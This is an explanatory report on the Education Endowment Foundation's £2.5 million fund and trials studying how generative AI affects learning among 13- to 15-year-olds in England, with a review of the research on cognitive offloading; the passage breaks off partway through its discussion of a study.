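# The Education Endowment Foundation's £2.5 million fund on generative AI and pupils' learning

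## The fund and the charity that runs it

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) is a charity that pays for experiments in England's schools and publishes the results. In June 2026 it opened a fund of up to £2.5 million for research on how generative AI affects pupils' learning. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, that produces text or other content on request. On 27 November 2026 the EEF announced three randomised controlled trials, which are experiments that assign people or schools to groups by chance. It plans to run them with pupils aged 13 to 15 in spring and summer 2027.

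### The June announcement

The fund opened on 8 June 2026, the date given in the EEF's tender document for research teams, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026). The press release that launched it, the EEF's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*, says applications open "today". Kenney reported the news three days later in the trade newspaper Schools Week, in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*.

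The EEF said it wanted to fill an "urgent evidence gap". Becky Francis, its chief executive, said that the collection of robust evidence on learning "has barely begun", especially for pupils under 16. Two of the EEF's other AI trials, published in December 2024 and October 2026, measured how long teachers spend planning lessons. In the first, teachers with ChatGPT needed 69% of the time that a comparison group spent planning without AI. The later trial, which the EEF describes in *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, involved 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. Those with Aila, an AI lesson planner from Oak National Academy, spent 76% as much time as the other group. These results are useful for understanding teachers' workload but have little bearing on what happens when pupils use AI themselves.

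The EEF is especially interested in cognitive offloading, the handing of a mental task, such as recalling, planning or drafting, to an external aid, here an AI tool. A pupil who asks a chatbot to outline an essay has offloaded the planning. This might free the pupil to concentrate on the argument, but it might also remove the effort through which people learn to plan, and leave the pupil remembering less a month later. The EEF mentioned both possibilities in its announcement and favoured neither.

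Within that focus, the call was broad. Researchers could study pupils using AI to summarise a text, work through a problem, research a new topic or get feedback on a draft. The EEF listed mostly cognitive outcomes (knowledge, conceptual understanding, working memory, problem-solving), but also allowed for motivation and resilience. The £2.5 million is the maximum for several studies combined.

The EEF also wants to know whether AI affects disadvantaged pupils differently, because its mission is to “break the link between family income and educational achievement”. These are pupils from poorer families, whom researchers in England usually identify by their eligibility for free school meals. A tool could raise the average score and still widen the gap between rich and poor if pupils with plenty of support at home used it to understand their work and others used it just to finish it. Francis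 warned of that kind of unintended consequence in June.

### Where the EEF came from and who pays for it

The coalition government announced an Education Endowment Fund in November 2010 and held an open competition to choose who would run it. Fourteen organisations showed an interest. According to the Department for Education's *Social mobility charities put in charge of fund for the poorest children*, published on 1 April 2011, the government chose the Sutton Trust, a foundation that works on social mobility, to lead the fund. Its partner was the Impetus Trust, which backs charities for disadvantaged young people. The two trusts founded the EEF that year with a £125 million grant from the Department for Education, the ministry responsible for schools in England, according to the EEF's *Founding partners*. They contributed £1 million between them, so more than 99% of the initial funding was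 public money.

The brief was narrower then. For the first two years, only underperforming schools in England, or bidders working with them, could apply, and every grant had to aim at raising the attainment of disadvantaged children. The trusts were to judge bids independently of government, but the department kept some control through the grant's conditions and formal reviews. One condition, according to *The Education Endowment Foundation*, a book chapter on the charity's role, was to spend £200 million over 15 years, £75 million more than the grant. In its first ten years, the EEF commissioned over 160 randomised controlled trials. In 2013 it became the What Works Centre for Education, part of a network of centres that gather evidence for public services.

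The original endowment was due to end in 2026. On 11 March 2022, Nadhim Zahawi, then education secretary, promised to renew it, according to the EEF's *New: Government confirms long-term funding for EEF* (2022). That September, the Department for Education announced a £137 million grant in *£200 million of funding announced to address the disadvantage gap*. Together with about £40 million left from the first endowment, the grant was meant to keep the charity going for at least another decade. Even if the EEF spends the AI fund's full £2.5 million, that will be less than 2% of the 2022 grant.

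The EEF is legally an independent charity, and ministers do not pick its projects, but it works closely with the Department for Education. Kenney called it “the government's go-to education research body”. The EEF's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* announced a national programme to test classroom technology, which the charity is also helping the department to run. According to Times Higher Education's *DfE unveils £6 million centres in ‘deliberate shift’ on research* (2026), the department has channelled most of its research money through the EEF since 2011, partly because Conservative ministers doubted the rigour of university education departments. In May 2026 it shifted somewhat and gave £6 million to two new research centres at universities, so “go-to” may now be slightly less accurate.

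“Government” here means the UK government acting for England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems, and the tender limits the AI research to pupils and schools in England.

### How the EEF gets its evidence

The EEF appoints an outside team from a standing panel of evaluators for each project it funds, according to its *Process and people*. Most evaluations have two parts. One estimates the effect on pupils' attainment, normally through a randomised controlled trial. The other examines how schools put the idea into practice, which helps to explain the result and shows what it would take to spread the approach. The EEF publishes every evaluation in full, whatever the outcome. This matters for AI because companies selling products have little reason to publicise disappointing trials. The charity is also able to recruit schools widely. The EEF counts 439 projects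 funded so far, and four-fifths of all state-funded schools have taken part in at least one.

Normally, a panel member independently tests a teaching programme that someone else has developed. For the AI fund, the EEF asked research teams to propose the studies as well as carry them out, using general-purpose chatbots that none of them built. It also opened the call to teams outside the panel, but the organisations it chose all appear on its list of evaluators. They are Verian, the Behavioural Insights Team, the University of Leeds, the National Centre for Social Research and University College London, which is listed through its Institute of Education. Google also funds the EEF through a separate grant of $2.4 million (£1.8 million) from its philanthropic arm, described in the EEF's *Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*.

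### The survey figure behind the fund

To show how widely AI tools are used, the EEF said that 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds turn to AI for help with “their literacy and learning”. The figure comes from the National Literacy Trust, a charity that promotes reading and writing, and it measures something broader than the EEF's description.

*Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025* (Picton, Clark and Bonafede, 2025) drew on the Trust's yearly survey, which ran in schools across the UK from January to March 2025. The survey reached 63,810 people aged 13 to 18, of whom 50,848 answered questions on whether they had heard of generative AI (the examples included ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Snapchat's My AI) and whether they had used it. Of those who answered, 96.9% had heard of it, and 66.5% of that group had used it, for any purpose and however rarely. That is about 64% of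 everyone who answered. Schools Week reported "more than two-thirds", which is slightly too high on either measure.

Among the users, 77% used AI at least once a month, and 60.9% of these regular users used it for help with homework. This means that about 31% of the teenagers who had heard of generative AI were using it at least monthly and getting homework help from it. That figure leaves out pupils who use AI for homework less than once a month and those who learn from it in other ways, so the share using AI “for learning” is probably between 31% and 66.5%.

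The sample is large but not random, because the Trust recruits schools through its own networks, newsletters and social media. About 87% of those who answered the AI questions went to school in England, and 90% were aged 13 to 16, so most of them are close to the group that the EEF wants to study. The accountancy firm KPMG paid for the research, according to the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers’ use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025).

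The figure is also out of date. The share who had used generative AI rose from 37.1% in 2023 to 77.1% in 2024, then fell to 66.5% in 2025. The EEF repeated the 2025 figure in its November announcement, but the National Literacy Trust's *Annual Literacy Survey* for January to March 2026 put the share at 79.0%. Some of this variation may come from differences in which schools took part each year. The share using generative AI at least once a week has risen each year, from 31.1% in 2024 to 45.6% in 2025 and 59.5% in 2026.

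The answers about how pupils use the tools are more telling for the EEF's purposes. In 2025, teenagers who received free school meals were about as likely as others to have used generative AI (66.7% against 67.0%). But 30.0% of them agreed that when they use it for homework they usually just copy what it tells them, against 24.0% of other teenagers. The difference by age was larger, with 26.8% of those aged 13 to 16 saying they copied, against 10.0% of those aged 16 to 18.

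### Why a trial, and why these year groups

A survey like this cannot show how AI affects learning. Picton and colleagues found that 28.6% of teenagers who do not enjoy reading usually copy the AI's answers, compared with 17.0% of those who do. If the copiers then did badly in an exam, the copying might be to blame, or they might have done badly anyway because they read less.

A randomised controlled trial gets round this by assigning pupils, classes or whole schools to groups at random, so that each group has a similar mix of keen and reluctant readers. One group gets the treatment being tested. The comparison group does not, and in most trials it carries on with what the EEF calls “business as usual”. If the groups are large enough and their scores differ at the end, the treatment is the most likely reason. The meaning of the result depends heavily on what the comparison group does. In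 the EEF's trials, some comparison pupils will work without AI and others will use a chatbot in its ordinary setting.

The trials involve pupils in Year 9 (ages 13 to 14) and Year 10 (ages 14 to 15). The EEF thought a long study would be harder to run with Year 11 pupils because they sit their GCSEs, the national subject exams that most pupils take at 16, at the end of that year. It set the lower age limit at 13 partly so that every participant would be above the age of digital consent, from which children can agree to an online service's use of their data without a parent.

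### Timeline

The June deadlines below come from the tender and its web page, the EEF's *Invitation to tender*. Everything after November 2026 is a plan. In June the EEF expected its first findings in 2027. Trials are due to run into the summer, which leaves a few months at most for marking, analysis and writing up.

- **8 June 2026:** the EEF opens the fund and invites expressions of interest.
- **18 June 2026:** last day for research teams to send in questions.
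- **23 June 2026:** date set for the EEF to publish its answers.
- **30 June 2026:** expressions of interest close.
- **27 November 2026:** the EEF announces the three trials and invites state-funded mainstream secondary schools in England to sign up.
- **Spring and summer 2027:** the trials run in schools.
- **During 2027:** first findings, if the June schedule holds.

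## What the tender asked for and how bids were scored

In the June tender, the EEF limited which pupils and software projects could study and what kind of evidence it would pay for. It expected to fund several projects and accepted that they would not cover the whole subject. Ultimately, it wanted to know which kinds of thinking pupils should keep doing for themselves and which they could share with a chatbot.

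### Pupils aged 13 to 15

Bids had to focus on pupils in England aged 13 to 15, either across that range or in a single year group. The EEF set these limits partly because of consent rules and the GCSE timetable, and partly to fill a gap in the existing research, much of which was on university students. It cited a 2025 review by Han and colleagues, *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes*, in which 80% of the 68 studies came from higher education.

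A review from Stanford University found a similar gap. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools ("K-12" is the American term for schooling up to about age 18). Only 20 had strong evidence of cause and effect. Much of the research involved people over 18 and looked at short-term results, sometimes from a single 20-minute session.

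The gap has since narrowed. The November update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 such papers published up to June 2026. The number of studies grew faster for student tools than for teacher tools.

The age range leaves out primary pupils, the youngest secondary pupils and anyone over 15. In the National Literacy Trust's 2025 survey, sixth-formers were much less likely than younger pupils to report copying AI's answers, so the results may not carry over to them.

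### General-purpose chatbots

The EEF asked for studies of general-purpose tools, naming ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, and told bidders to avoid products made for education, such as AI tutors. It wanted findings that would apply to more than one product. It can also test specialised products through its joint programme on classroom technology with the Department for Education. The two plan up to 100 rapid evaluations in schools and colleges, followed by randomised trials.

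The one partial exception was the guided mode that several chatbots now have, in which the software asks questions and gives hints instead of giving the answer. The EEF called these "study modes" and thought they could be promising to test without tying the research too closely to one product. A guided mode differs only slightly from an AI tutor, since it does much of the same work. But it is part of a chatbot that pupils may already use, and they can usually switch back to standard mode, in which the chatbot will normally just answer.

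The exclusion limits what the research can show. Fesler and colleagues found more promise in tools with teaching guardrails, such as tutoring chatbots that give step-by-step reasoning, than in general-purpose AI. A poor result for Gemini or Copilot would therefore be weak evidence about a well-made AI tutor. But a trial of a specialised tutor would show little about pupils who type homework questions into ChatGPT, which was the EEF's original concern.

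General-purpose tools also create more work for researchers. Bidders had to show how they would meet the government's product safety standards and deal with any risks the software did not already cover, including risks to pupils' privacy. Companies update their chatbots often, so a finding can go out of date quickly. The EEF asked for rapid reporting, with interim reports from longer projects.

### A credible comparison

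The EEF required every bid to include a "credible counterfactual", a believable estimate of what would have happened to the same pupils without the treatment, normally based on a comparison group. It warned that purely descriptive or correlational studies were "unlikely to be competitive". A team that proposed to collect pupils' chat histories and look for links with their grades would probably have lost, however large its sample.

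The June press release allowed designs other than randomised trials, but all three winning projects are randomised trials. Bidders could assign whole schools, classes or individual pupils to the groups. Assigning pupils individually gives a more precise result for a given number of pupils, but those in the AI group may show the chatbot to classmates who are supposed to work without it. Assigning whole schools (a form of cluster randomisation) largely prevents this but requires many more pupils.

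The EEF also mentioned parallel and cross-over trials. In a parallel trial each group stays with one treatment throughout, while in a cross-over trial the groups swap, so every pupil works both with and without AI. A cross-over trial compares pupils with themselves, which removes much of the noise, but it is awkward for research on learning. Pupils cannot unlearn a topic before the swap, so the researchers need a second topic of similar difficulty, and habits from the first half may carry over.

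The studies could take place in a laboratory or in schools, although the EEF preferred those most likely to help teachers. Teams proposing a laboratory study, where researchers can control which software pupils open, had to explain how their findings would apply to ordinary lessons. Teams working in schools had to consider other AI tools that pupils might use, in class or at home.

Full proposals also needed a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how using AI should lead to the expected result. For example, a team might argue that hints keep pupils working on a problem for longer, and that this extra effort helps them remember the method. The researchers could then check whether pupils did work for longer. If scores didn't rise, they would have some idea of which step had failed.

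These rules leave out AI use outside experiments. A trial can show what happens when a teacher tells pupils to revise with a chatbot for an hour, but it takes surveys and observation to find out how many would choose to do so and whether they would use it in the same way at home. Bidders could add surveys or observation to a trial but were unlikely to win with them alone.

### What to measure and when

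The EEF expected each study's primary outcome, the main measure of AI's effect, to be "proximal", meaning close to the activity under test. If pupils use a chatbot to revise photosynthesis, a test on photosynthesis is proximal, unlike their GCSE science grade two years later. A short trial is much more likely to affect the test score.

The same closeness can make a product look more effective than it is. The EEF observed that most existing studies relied on outcomes of this kind, often measured straight after a short period of use or matched closely to a particular tool's purpose. It kept the proximal measure but asked bidders to address medium- and long-term effects too. Pupils might do better at first and later remember no more than anyone else, or even less. The opposite could also happen. The EEF suggested, for example, starting with a single subject and then testing whether any benefit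 transferred to another.

Long follow-ups are difficult because the researchers soon lose control of who uses AI. Suppose that revising with a chatbot adds four marks to a later test, and that half the comparison group revise with one at home. The researchers would then measure a difference of only about two marks between the groups, half the true effect. The EEF acknowledged the problem and said it would accept practical compromises on "perfect experimental control".

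The winning teams seem to have compromised a good deal. The longest gap between learning and testing that the EEF mentioned in November was around three weeks, in the University of Leeds trial. That is long enough to test retention (what pupils still know some time after learning it), but few teachers would call it long-term. The teams may add later tests when they publish their detailed plans.

The tender also does not explicitly require pupils to take the final test without AI. Measuring what they know more or less requires this, since a pupil using a chatbot could score well without learning anything. In the November announcement, the EEF specified a test without AI for the Behavioural Insights Team's trial.

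### Pupils' earlier use of AI

The EEF required every team to collect data on pupils' previous experience of AI. Other background information was optional, including records of what pupils typed, their reasons for using AI and the part teachers or family played.

Earlier experience matters because few of these pupils will be new to generative AI. The "no AI" group in a trial will therefore mostly be pupils who have used it before and have agreed to stop temporarily.

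Random assignment should spread experienced users fairly evenly between the groups, so the main comparison works without this information. It is useful for showing who gained. An average effect of zero could hide a benefit for pupils who already knew how to question a chatbot and a loss for those who did not. Disadvantaged pupils may have had less practice at this. Any such difference would still be hard to interpret, because experienced users may also differ from other pupils in reading ability or in how much they like school.

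### From a short outline to a grant

Any legally constituted organisation could apply, but individuals could not. Organisations based abroad had to know enough about English schools or have partners who did. The process had two written stages, and the dates below are those the EEF planned in June.

Teams first sent an expression of interest of up to 2,000 words, due by 5pm on 30 June, 22 days after the fund opened. It described the study's aims, its broad design and who would find the results useful. Teams also attached full CVs, which did not count towards the word limit.

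The EEF planned to invite its shortlisted teams on 16 July to write full proposals of up to 7,000 words, due on 2 September. Most of that time fell in the school summer holidays, when it is hard to ask teachers whether a plan would work. Each proposal had to include a calculation of how many pupils the study needed, its outcome measures, ethical issues and a budget. Teams also had to say which parts of the design they were still unsure about and how they would settle them. The EEF could invite strong bidders to a meeting before choosing.

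It gave itself two weeks to do this, with a decision due on 16 September. The EEF scheduled set-up meetings with the chosen teams from 20 September to 2 October, but its Grants Committee still had to approve the projects for funding in November. The announcement on 27 November fits that schedule.

After the award, each team must produce a study plan, which other experts review and the EEF publishes. If a plan appears before the results, readers can check whether the researchers changed their main measure after seeing the data. The EEF may also set up an independent advisory board for a study, and would choose its members jointly with the research team.

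### How the scores add up

The EEF's own staff scored bids at both stages on a scale from 0 to 4. A bid that gave no relevant information on a criterion got 0. Bids that met some of the requirements got 1 or 2, depending on how well they were explained. Bids that met the requirements in full, with detailed evidence, got 3, and those that went beyond them got 4.

The first stage had three equally weighted criteria: the team's knowledge of the subject, its record with the relevant research methods, and the proposed approach. Two-thirds of the marks were therefore for the team. At the second stage, the EEF gave 35% of the marks to the team, 40% to the method, 15% to value for money, and 10% to research governance, which covers ethics, data protection, inclusion and risk.

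In an invented example of second-stage scoring, Bid A has the stronger team and Bid B has the stronger method. The example assumes that the EEF multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

| Criterion | Weight | Bid A: score | Bid A: points | Bid B: score | Bid B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 35% | 4 | 1.40 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Method | 40% | 3 | 1.20 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Governance | 10% | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |
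| Value for money | 15% | 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.45 |
| **Total** | | | **3.20** | | **3.40** |

Bid B wins by 0.20 points. Value for money accounts for 0.15 of that, and the other 0.05 is the amount by which Bid B's stronger method outweighs Bid A's stronger team. If Bid A had also scored 3 on value for money, it would still have lost, by 3.35 to 3.40.

The two stages can also rank the same bidders differently. For example, a little-known team with an excellent design might score 2 on both first-stage criteria about the team and 4 on its approach, an average of 2.67. An established team with a weaker idea might score 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. If both reached the second stage and scored 3 on governance and value for money, the little-known team would win by 3.05 to 2.95, but its lower first-stage average might keep it from getting there. This could help explain why every winner came from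 the EEF's existing list of evaluators. Experienced evaluators may also have written the best proposals, and nobody outside the charity can tell without the scores.

The low weight on governance is surprising for research in which 13-year-olds use chatbots. The tender sets no minimum for any criterion, so a proposal with 0 for governance and full marks everywhere else would score 3.60 and beat both bids in the table. Such a bid would probably still fail, because the EEF separately required teams to meet safety standards and the Grants Committee had the final decision.

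### The budget and the missing figures

The EEF gave bidders no indicative budget and said it would judge costs against each team's proposed design, so a larger trial would not automatically count as worse value than a smaller one. The EEF's June press release gave the £2.5 million ceiling for the whole programme, and Kenney reported it while the call was still open. Bidders could therefore know the total but not how many projects would share it. Omitting a target figure discourages teams from pricing their bids just below it, but it also leaves them to guess how large a trial the funder can afford.

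The EEF does not appear to have published the size of the three grants. The full £2.5 million would average about £833,000 per team, but the projects differ widely in size. According to the EEF, Verian is seeking up to 51 schools, the Behavioural Insights Team up to 63 and the Leeds team up to 20. The EEF may also have awarded less than the full amount, since it committed only to spending "up to" £2.5 million.

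The number of bids does not seem to be public either, so it is impossible to tell how competitive the bidding was. The EEF promised to post answers to bidders' questions on the tender's web page on 23 June, but no copy appears to be available now. By 9 November, the EEF's index of tenders did not list the AI call.

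## How handing thinking to AI could help or harm learning

The tender centres on cognitive offloading, an idea older than ChatGPT. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it as using "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so that the task demands less thought. Their examples, tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment, are everyday habits that few people would want to give up.

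The EEF's tender defines offloading more narrowly. It covers only thinking that pupils hand to a generative AI system, not to a notebook or calculator, and that "would otherwise be undertaken by the learner". Under this definition, a pupil who would have handed in nothing has not offloaded any thinking by submitting a chatbot's essay.

According to IE University's *The student brain in the age of generative AI*, Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" for cases in which people leave both the work and the judgement to the AI. People who offload in the older sense still judge the result themselves. The EEF's definition of offloading covers both, because it counts evaluation among the things a pupil can offload.

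### Performance and learning

Suppose Sam, a Year 9 pupil, has to explain for homework why his heart beats faster when he runs. A full answer has to link several ideas. His muscles need more energy when he runs, so they respire faster, which uses more oxygen and glucose and makes more carbon dioxide. His heart speeds up to deliver the oxygen and glucose and carry away the carbon dioxide.

Sam could write the answer alone, write it and ask a chatbot to fix only the spelling and layout, or paste the question into a chatbot in standard mode and copy out the reply. Suppose his solo answer gets 3 marks out of 6, because he forgets the carbon dioxide and the teacher struggles to follow him. The tidied version gets 4, since it is readable but still lacks the carbon dioxide, and the copied reply gets 6.

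These marks measure performance, the quality of the work Sam produces with whatever help he has. Learning is what he can do later without help, such as explaining the same thing after three weeks in an unaided assessment (a test taken without AI). The 6 mostly reflects how good the chatbot is at biology, so his teacher can learn almost nothing from it about what Sam can do himself.

In studies of AI, students who use it often perform better on tasks without learning more. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on AI in programming courses. Students with AI finished tasks faster and scored higher on them, but did not learn significantly more. Students can even perform better while learning less, as they did in a maths trial that Bastani and colleagues ran in a Turkish high school.

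### How offloading could do harm

The pessimistic account begins with recall. To answer alone, Sam has to remember what respiration uses up and produces, which psychologists call retrieval practice. In experiments, people who test themselves on a text usually remember more of it days later than people who spend the same time rereading it, although rereading can lead to better scores on a test taken straight away. When Sam copies the chatbot's answer, he misses this practice and doesn't strengthen his memory of the material.

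He also skips the effort of fitting the ideas together. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the phrase "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down while they learn but help them remember later. Chatbots are very good at removing obstacles, and in standard mode they have no way to distinguish the ones Sam needed. Some difficulties don't help learning, though. If Sam never understood respiration, he won't learn it by searching his memory.

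Next, Sam may overestimate what he knows. The chatbot's explanation is clear and each step seems obvious as he reads it, so he may think he has learned the topic and decide not to revise it. There is some evidence against this happening. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total, in which participants who learned from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. People can apparently notice that they have learned less, at least when researchers ask them.

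Finally, Sam may turn to the chatbot sooner next time. Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin tested a version of this with internet search, in research covered by Medical Xpress' *Cognitive offloading* (2016). They gave people hard trivia questions, which one group could look up and the other had to answer from memory. Then both groups got easier questions and could use Google. Those who had searched before were more likely to search again, and 30% of them did not try to answer a single easy question from memory, according to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*. The experiment shows how quickly a habit can form, but not that anyone's memory got worse.

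*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that these steps may form a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work, become less able to do it themselves and so delegate more. The idea is based on a survey of 299 science, technology, engineering and maths students, a sample size reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Showing that the cycle exists would require measuring the same students repeatedly. The survey found that older students and those with more AI experience were no more careful in how they used it. If that holds for teenagers, schools cannot count on pupils to stop copying as they get older.

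### How it could help

The argument that handing thinking to AI could help learning starts from the fact that people can hold and use only a small amount of information in working memory at once. The psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory divides the demands on working memory into three types. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. Extraneous load comes from how it is presented or from largely unrelated tasks. Germane load is the effort that goes into understanding. A good lesson keeps extraneous load low so that pupils have attention left for the ideas.

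Sam is a poor speller. While he works out how to write "respiration", he loses his place in the chain from muscles to heart, which may be why he forgets the carbon dioxide. If he knows the chatbot will correct his spelling afterwards, he can ignore spelling and think about the biology. He still has to recall and connect everything himself.

Research on calculators offers some evidence that handing part of the thinking to a tool can help learning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills, although teachers had feared the opposite. But calculator users still have to decide which sum to do, while a pupil can paste a question into an AI tool without understanding it. The EEF's tender cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 34 studies by Ma and Zhong, which found that generative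 AI improved learning outcomes overall and significantly reduced extraneous load, the mental effort that doesn't contribute to learning.

Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* offers a more radical defence of offloading, drawing on the philosopher Andy Clark, who sees tools as a normal part of human thinking. It argues that if a phone always gives reliable directions, it makes little difference whether the route is stored in the phone or in the brain. This argument works well for driving to an unfamiliar town, but less well for Sam, who will sit his GCSEs without a chatbot and needs to know some biology to notice when it is wrong.

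What counts as a side task depends on the lesson. In biology, Sam can probably leave his spelling to a chatbot with little harm to his learning, but in English, spelling and structure may be what the teacher wants him to practise. A chatbot may also do more than the side task. If Sam asks it to tidy his answer, it could add the missing sentence about carbon dioxide, and he might not notice.

### Where the two accounts disagree

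If Sam already half knows the topic, both accounts predict that he will remember least from copying. They differ on the tidied answer. On the retrieval practice account, it should help his memory about as much as working alone, since he recalls the same facts either way. On the cognitive load account, it should help more, because he has more attention to spare while he recalls them.

They also disagree about beginners. Research on cognitive load has found that people new to a topic often learn more by studying a worked solution than by struggling to produce one. The chatbot's full answer might be the best option for a pupil who has missed the lessons on respiration, provided he studies it. The EEF listed worked examples among the uses of AI that bidders could test.

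| How Sam answers | Homework mark (invented) | Later unaided test, if retrieval matters most | Later unaided test, if load matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3 out of 6 | Best | Middling |
| AI fixes spelling and layout | 4 out of 6 | About as good as alone | Best |
| AI writes the answer | 6 out of 6 | Worst | Worst, unless the topic is new to him and he studies the answer |

An experiment that compares only the top and bottom rows cannot show which account is right, because both predict that pupils who work alone will do better. The difference matters to teachers because one account suggests keeping AI away from most of the work and the other suggests giving AI the right part of it.

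### Deciding when to ask

Outside an experiment, Sam looks at the question and chooses his own row of the table. Risko and Gilbert proposed that people make this choice using metacognition, their judgements about their own thinking. Sam has a rough idea of how likely he is to get the answer right alone, how much effort it would take and how good the chatbot is.

Any of these beliefs can be wrong, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes such mistakes as a frequent cause of offloading. If Sam underrates his knowledge of biology, he will ask for an answer he could have worked out, and lose the practice. If he overrates it, he may confidently write something false and never check it. Overrating the chatbot is also a problem. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less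 critical thinking.

Good self-knowledge would not fully solve the problem. Sam may correctly judge that he would get 3 marks alone and 6 with the chatbot. If he wants the marks, copying is the sensible choice, and the harm only shows up in a test some weeks later. To choose differently, a pupil would have to care about that test and know that copying hurts their chances in it.

It may be possible to change what people ask of an AI assistant without taking it away. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) sorted participants' requests to an assistant into guided help, intermediate results and complete answers. Some participants got metacognitive feedback, meant to make them think about how they were learning. They were about as likely as the others to use the assistant, but they asked for fewer complete answers and were less likely to ask for one on question after question.

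Among all 558 participants, those who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the later unaided test. The analysis accounted for how confident people felt, but the researchers call it exploratory. People who know less are likely to ask for more answers and also to score lower, so the pattern does not prove that the requests caused the lower scores. The EEF-funded University of Leeds trial will examine school pupils' choice to offload thinking to AI.

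### Brain activity in people writing essays

Three earlier studies looked at what people do, or how hard they think, while they work with AI. In the best known, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recruited students aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes to write a short essay on questions such as "should we always think before we speak?" One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use Google without AI answers, and the third had no online tools. Each group had 18 people, who wrote three essays under the same conditions while wearing an electroencephalography (EEG) cap that recorded their brain activity.

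The researchers measured connectivity, roughly how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. In a fourth session, 18 participants swapped conditions and returned to a topic they had written about. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed more connectivity than they had with it, but less than people who had worked without tools from the start.

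The researchers called this "cognitive debt", a phrase that became much better known than the details of the study. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raised many problems with the study, including its size. They calculated that it needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the less demanding and more usual standard of 80%, it would still have needed about 100, nearly twice the 54 who took part. Only 18 of those stayed for the session on lasting effects.

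The EEG analysis is also hard to check. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. Stanković and colleagues could not work out how Kosmyna's team chose these tests or how strictly it corrected for their number. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives even if the groups did not differ. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group appears to have had more significant connections than the group without tools.

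The evidence on memory also has problems. People who used Google could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools, so outside help alone did not seem to harm recall. ChatGPT users may have quoted badly because they had not written the sentences, and quoting is a poor test of understanding. The paper also contradicts itself on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

The team does not appear to have published a formal reply, but some of its own cautions came earlier. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumber" or causes "brain damage", and said that peer review had only just begun. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team lists the small local sample and the use of a single chatbot as limitations. The team also says it did not divide the writing into stages,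 such as coming up with ideas and drafting. So the study cannot show which part of the work is harmful to hand over, which is what the EEF most wants to know.

Even a solid finding on connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna told a reporter that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* It could mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. People who moved from unaided writing to ChatGPT showed an increase, which the neuroscientist Adam Green called the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna suggested that the timing of AI use might matter. Perhaps Sam would do best to try the question first and ask the chatbot afterwards, although results from 18 adults are weak evidence for homework advice.

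The EEF's tender summarises the study in one sentence and omits both its sample size and the criticism published five months earlier. The study is the weakest of the three as evidence about learning.

### Planning and mental effort

In *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2024), Fan and colleagues randomly divided 117 university students into four groups for a writing task. One group had ChatGPT, one a human expert, one a set of writing analytics tools and one no extra support. The researchers recorded how the students planned, checked and revised their work.

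The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge than the other groups and were no better at applying it to something new. The groups also worked differently. Fan and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT might make students "lazy" about planning and monitoring, because the tool does some of both. If this happened to Sam, he would stop asking himself whether his explanation makes sense.

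The study had about 29 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference in knowledge. It found no harm to learning compared with having no support, but the better essays did not come with more learning. The researchers interpreted this pattern as "laziness" and said only that AI may trigger it. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, doubts the study's design but thinks the concept is useful because it draws attention to how passive students become in the rest of the task.

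Later writers have sometimes cited the study for findings it doesn't contain. For example, *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) appears to cite it for the claim that offloading can stunt intrinsic motivation, but Fan and colleagues measured intrinsic motivation after the task and found no difference between the groups.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, came closer to testing the theories. In spring 2023 they asked 91 students at a German university to research whether a friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half, chosen at random, used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the rest used Google. After exactly 20 minutes, the students rated how demanding the research had been and wrote their advice without notes. The writing task was therefore an unaided test, though a very early one.

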